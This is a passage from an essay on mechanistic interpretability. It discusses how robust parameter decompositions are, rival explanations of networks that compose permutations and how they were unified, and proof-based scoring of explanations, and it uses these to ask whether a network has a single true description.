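This is why they make the adversary use the same choices across many inputs. The noise differs from input to input, so a choice that exploits it on one will do little on most others, while a systematic fault will show up on many. The adversary can still do a great deal of damage if it has time to search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could push the model's predictions from the original's, depending on how many times it could adjust its choices:

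| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. A model that gave all 50,277 of its tokens equal probability would score less than 11, so at 320 steps the adversary makes the model much worse than uniform guessing. There is also no natural number of steps at which to stop the adversary, because the divergence was still rising at the end. If it had levelled off, its final level could have served as the decomposition's degree of faithfulness.

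Bushnaq and colleagues believe a better decomposition could be substantially more robust. They don't claim to know how much robustness is enough, and they suggest deciding that on practical grounds. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove the parts that matter for biology and want everything else to work as before. If the decomposition is robust to the changes people are likely to make, on the inputs they care about, failures elsewhere may not matter.

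They acknowledge that in the noisy network the idle circuits are somewhat involved in producing the output, so a description that omits them isn't completely faithful. They call it "mostly" faithful and say that the gain in brevity is usually "worth it to us". The people using the description therefore decide how much faithfulness to give up for a given gain in brevity.

They also suggest a way to avoid fixing the rate in advance. Their current method sorts parts roughly into important and unimportant. A future version could estimate, for each input, how much accuracy we must demand before each part is worth including. A single decomposition would then provide descriptions at different levels of detail, from a short sketch to a full account that recovers the model's performance. The existing decomposition allows a crude version of this. Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above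 zero recovers about 12% of the original model's training, and keeping only those above 0.5 recovers 8.0%.

The proposal suits a monist fairly well, because descriptions at every resolution would come from one list of parts, and the user's purposes would determine only how far down the list to read. But one list may not be the best at every resolution. In the table of three decompositions, the coarse one need not be a selection of parts from the fine one, and its parts might overlap the fine parts without matching them.

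### Networks that multiply permutations

In one well-studied case, researchers gave different accounts of the same kind of network, and later researchers combined those accounts. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to compose two permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in five places, and given two of these rearrangements, the network must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order. The networks learn this task perfectly or almost perfectly. The 120 rearrangements form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone.

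In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group gives each element a matrix, and multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller ones. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix for ab, and then scores every possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ changes nothing, which means c is the right answer.

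A 12-hour clock illustrates the scoring, with each hour as a rotation by 30 degrees. An answer to 5 + 9 is scored by the trace of the rotation that remains after subtracting it, and a rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ. The correct answer, 2, leaves a full turn and scores 2. The answer 3 is 30 degrees off and scores 1.73, and 8 is half a turn off and scores −2.

Chughtai and colleagues had strong evidence. In their main network, two irreducible representations, one with 1×1 matrices and one with 4×4 matrices, explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the network's error by 70%. Removing the 4×4 product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also found that networks trained from different seeds use different representations. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers can still discover which ones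 a network uses only after training. This variation between networks doesn't count against monism, which is about the decompositions of a single network.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for the 1×1 kind, where this is ordinary multiplication. Instead, they found neurons that track where a card goes. One neuron might check whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. It assigns a number to the place where the first rearrangement puts that card, and another to the place from which the second rearrangement fills place 5:

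| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rearrangement puts the card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second rearrangement fills place 5 from here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two places match, the numbers cancel. If the card goes to place 2 but place 5 is filled from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron fires, which rules out place 5 as the card's final place. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. By checking all 25 pairs of card and place, it can identify any rearrangement. The rearrangements that send a given card to a given place form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a subgroup.

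Stander and colleagues had strong evidence too. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron that didn't follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the signs of one rearrangement's numbers reduced accuracy to zero, and reversing both left it at 100%, as the cancelling predicts. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which doesn't turn negative sums into zero, the loss fell. They thought most of the earlier evidence was compatible with cosets, and argued that the two algorithms can't be equivalent because there are many more subgroups than irreducible representations.

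Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both sets of results. It is easiest to picture with four cards. There is a representation whose matrices turn and reflect a regular tetrahedron, so that its four corners change places as the cards do. If b is a corner and a is a fixed direction, a neuron's input weight for the rearrangement g has the form

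f(g) = aᵀ ρ(g) b

where ρ(g) is the matrix for g. In words, the neuron moves the corner and measures how far it then extends along a. The weights are built from an irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They also depend only on where the corner lands, so they are the same for all the rearrangements that send it to the same place, which is the coset pattern. With five cards, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions replace the corners.

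Wu and colleagues prove that a set of input weights has this form exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier studies described. Neither property is enough alone. In their account, each pair of corners has one neuron, or a few that work together, so the five vectors need 25 neurons. Another representation with 4×4 matrices needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn it less often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues.

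### Scoring explanations by what they prove

Wu and colleagues graded each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. They wrote programs that compute this minimum from the network's weights and the explanation, and the minimum has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of rearrangements, it works out the right answer's lead over the other answers in the idealised network's scores, and how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible gap, the real network must be right as well.

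Anyone can find a network's accuracy without an explanation by trying all 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should make the proof cheaper. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network's symmetry means that checking one pair is enough to know how it performs on all of them. They tested 100 networks:

| Explanation | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (try every pair) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
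| Wu and colleagues, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | |
| Cosets | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because about half of the networks got one close to 100% and the rest got none. When Wu and colleagues looked at the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from their account, which an explanation that merely sounded right would not have revealed. For example, the direction a sometimes varied between neurons that should have shared it.

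The 0% for cosets doesn't show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the account leaves open, and they acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. They consider a good guarantee strong evidence for an explanation and a poor one only weak evidence against it. They found the reverse for interventions. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments.

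Proofs give a monist a much better measure than most, because a false explanation can't yield a guarantee higher than the network's true accuracy. But the measure includes both guaranteed accuracy and computing time, so a monist again has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. Trying every pair guarantees a higher accuracy but takes longer than the proof based on Wu and colleagues' account. Averaged over all 100 networks, trying every pair is the better choice unless a second of computing is worth more than about 34 percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. Adding cards shifts the balance toward the faster proof. A sixth card makes the group six times as large, which multiplies the work of trying every pair by 216 and the work of the other proof by only 36, if the hidden layer stays the same size.

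A good guarantee doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, either. Algebra shows that the three-neuron network always gives the same output as 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂). A proof about the network could therefore use this formula without weakening the guarantee, even though the network doesn't compute its output that way. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the real and idealised networks neuron by neuron, but they added that restriction to the proofs themselves, and the guarantee doesn't require it.

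### One account or a better compromise

A monist can fairly present this history as a success. Two teams disagreed about what a network was doing. Further study of the weights showed that each had described part of one structure, so they could resolve the disagreement without compromising or agreeing on a purpose.

Later work mostly supports this reading. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training should push each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), with weights of the simple product form that Wu and colleagues had found by inspection. The proof covers any finite group but assumes neurons that square their input, and the main theorem doesn't require b to belong to a small set of corners. It therefore supports the part about representations more than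 the part about cosets. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies products of several elements and shows that two-layer networks learn one irreducible representation at a time. Marchetti and colleagues regard their neurons' form as essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues'. For the related task of clock arithmetic, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes several different circuits as versions of one abstract algorithm based on approximate cosets.

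The result could also be called a compromise. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier studies described, but the combined account fits only 55. The earlier descriptions cover more networks in less detail. We can't rank the three accounts without deciding how much coverage to give up for detail.

For monism, though, the 55 networks that fit matter more than the 45 that don't, because monism is about one network at a time. The two earlier accounts were incomplete in different ways. In the networks that fit, the combined account implies what both got right, so it is better than either, and we can prefer it without deciding how to weigh their strengths against each other. The teams did contradict each other over whether the network multiplies matrices, but they were disagreeing about how to interpret what the neurons do together, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained.

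The convergence of these three accounts doesn't rule out a fourth that would do as well. All three teams started from the same neurons and asked what each one computes. None of them looked for a rival account that divides the weights differently, whereas Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for such rivals in much smaller networks. The task was also unusually favourable, because mathematicians had worked out the theory of these groups long before anyone trained a network on them, so the researchers knew what kind of structure to look for. Researchers studying a network trained on English have no comparable theory to guide them.

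### What an approximation is an approximation of

The monist has a more direct reply, which is that degrees of faithfulness presuppose monism. One decomposition can be closer to the truth than another only if there is a truth to be close to, just as maps of a coastline can be more or less accurate only because there is one coastline. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to discard the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness, but they still describe an interpretation as an approximation of the model's "true reasoning process".

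They do presuppose one target. The network has one set of weights and performs one series of operations on each input, and nobody in this debate denies it. But a single target doesn't guarantee a single best description, just as a coastline doesn't have a single best map. Every map at a scale of one to a million omits most of the bays, and sailors and hikers will want to keep different ones. Having a target also doesn't tell us how to measure distance from it, as the example of algorithms P and Q showed.

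If we allow less and less error and ignore length, the approximations for a language model may approach nothing more than the full list of weights and the operations that use them. That description is unique, apart from relabelling, in the way the monist wants, but researchers already had it before they started. It isn't divided into anything larger than single weights, and it would be just as exact for a network with no meaningful mechanisms. If the monist also asks for a division, the limit is no longer unique, because the identity matrix can be split into axis pieces or rotated pieces, and both sets sum to it exactly.

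The monist could answer that the target is the structure in the weights, such as the tetrahedron that Wu and colleagues found, rather than the list of weights itself. That is a better target, and it seems to exist in the networks that fit their account. But a description in terms of the tetrahedron only approximates the weights, with small errors that Wu and colleagues had to bound. Anyone who calls the tetrahedron the target and the remaining differences noise has already decided that its brevity is worth those errors. Any sensible weighting of brevity against error supports that decision when a network follows the pattern almost perfectly. But in a language model, where the important parts alone recover about 12% of the training, the decision depends on which sensible weighting is used.

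A monist could still look for a single hierarchy. If the best short description of a network always turned out to be a merged or shortened version of the best long one, the exchange rate would determine only how much detail to report. Researchers could test this by decomposing one network at several rates and checking whether the parts found at one rate nest inside those found at another. The closest results so far are discouraging. Many features from Leask and colleagues' larger autoencoders broke down into several that looked unrelated, and Vigouroux and Sharkey's parts for two prompts were not simply a coarser grouping of the parts in the full decomposition. However, neither study varied the exchange rate while holding everything else fixed.
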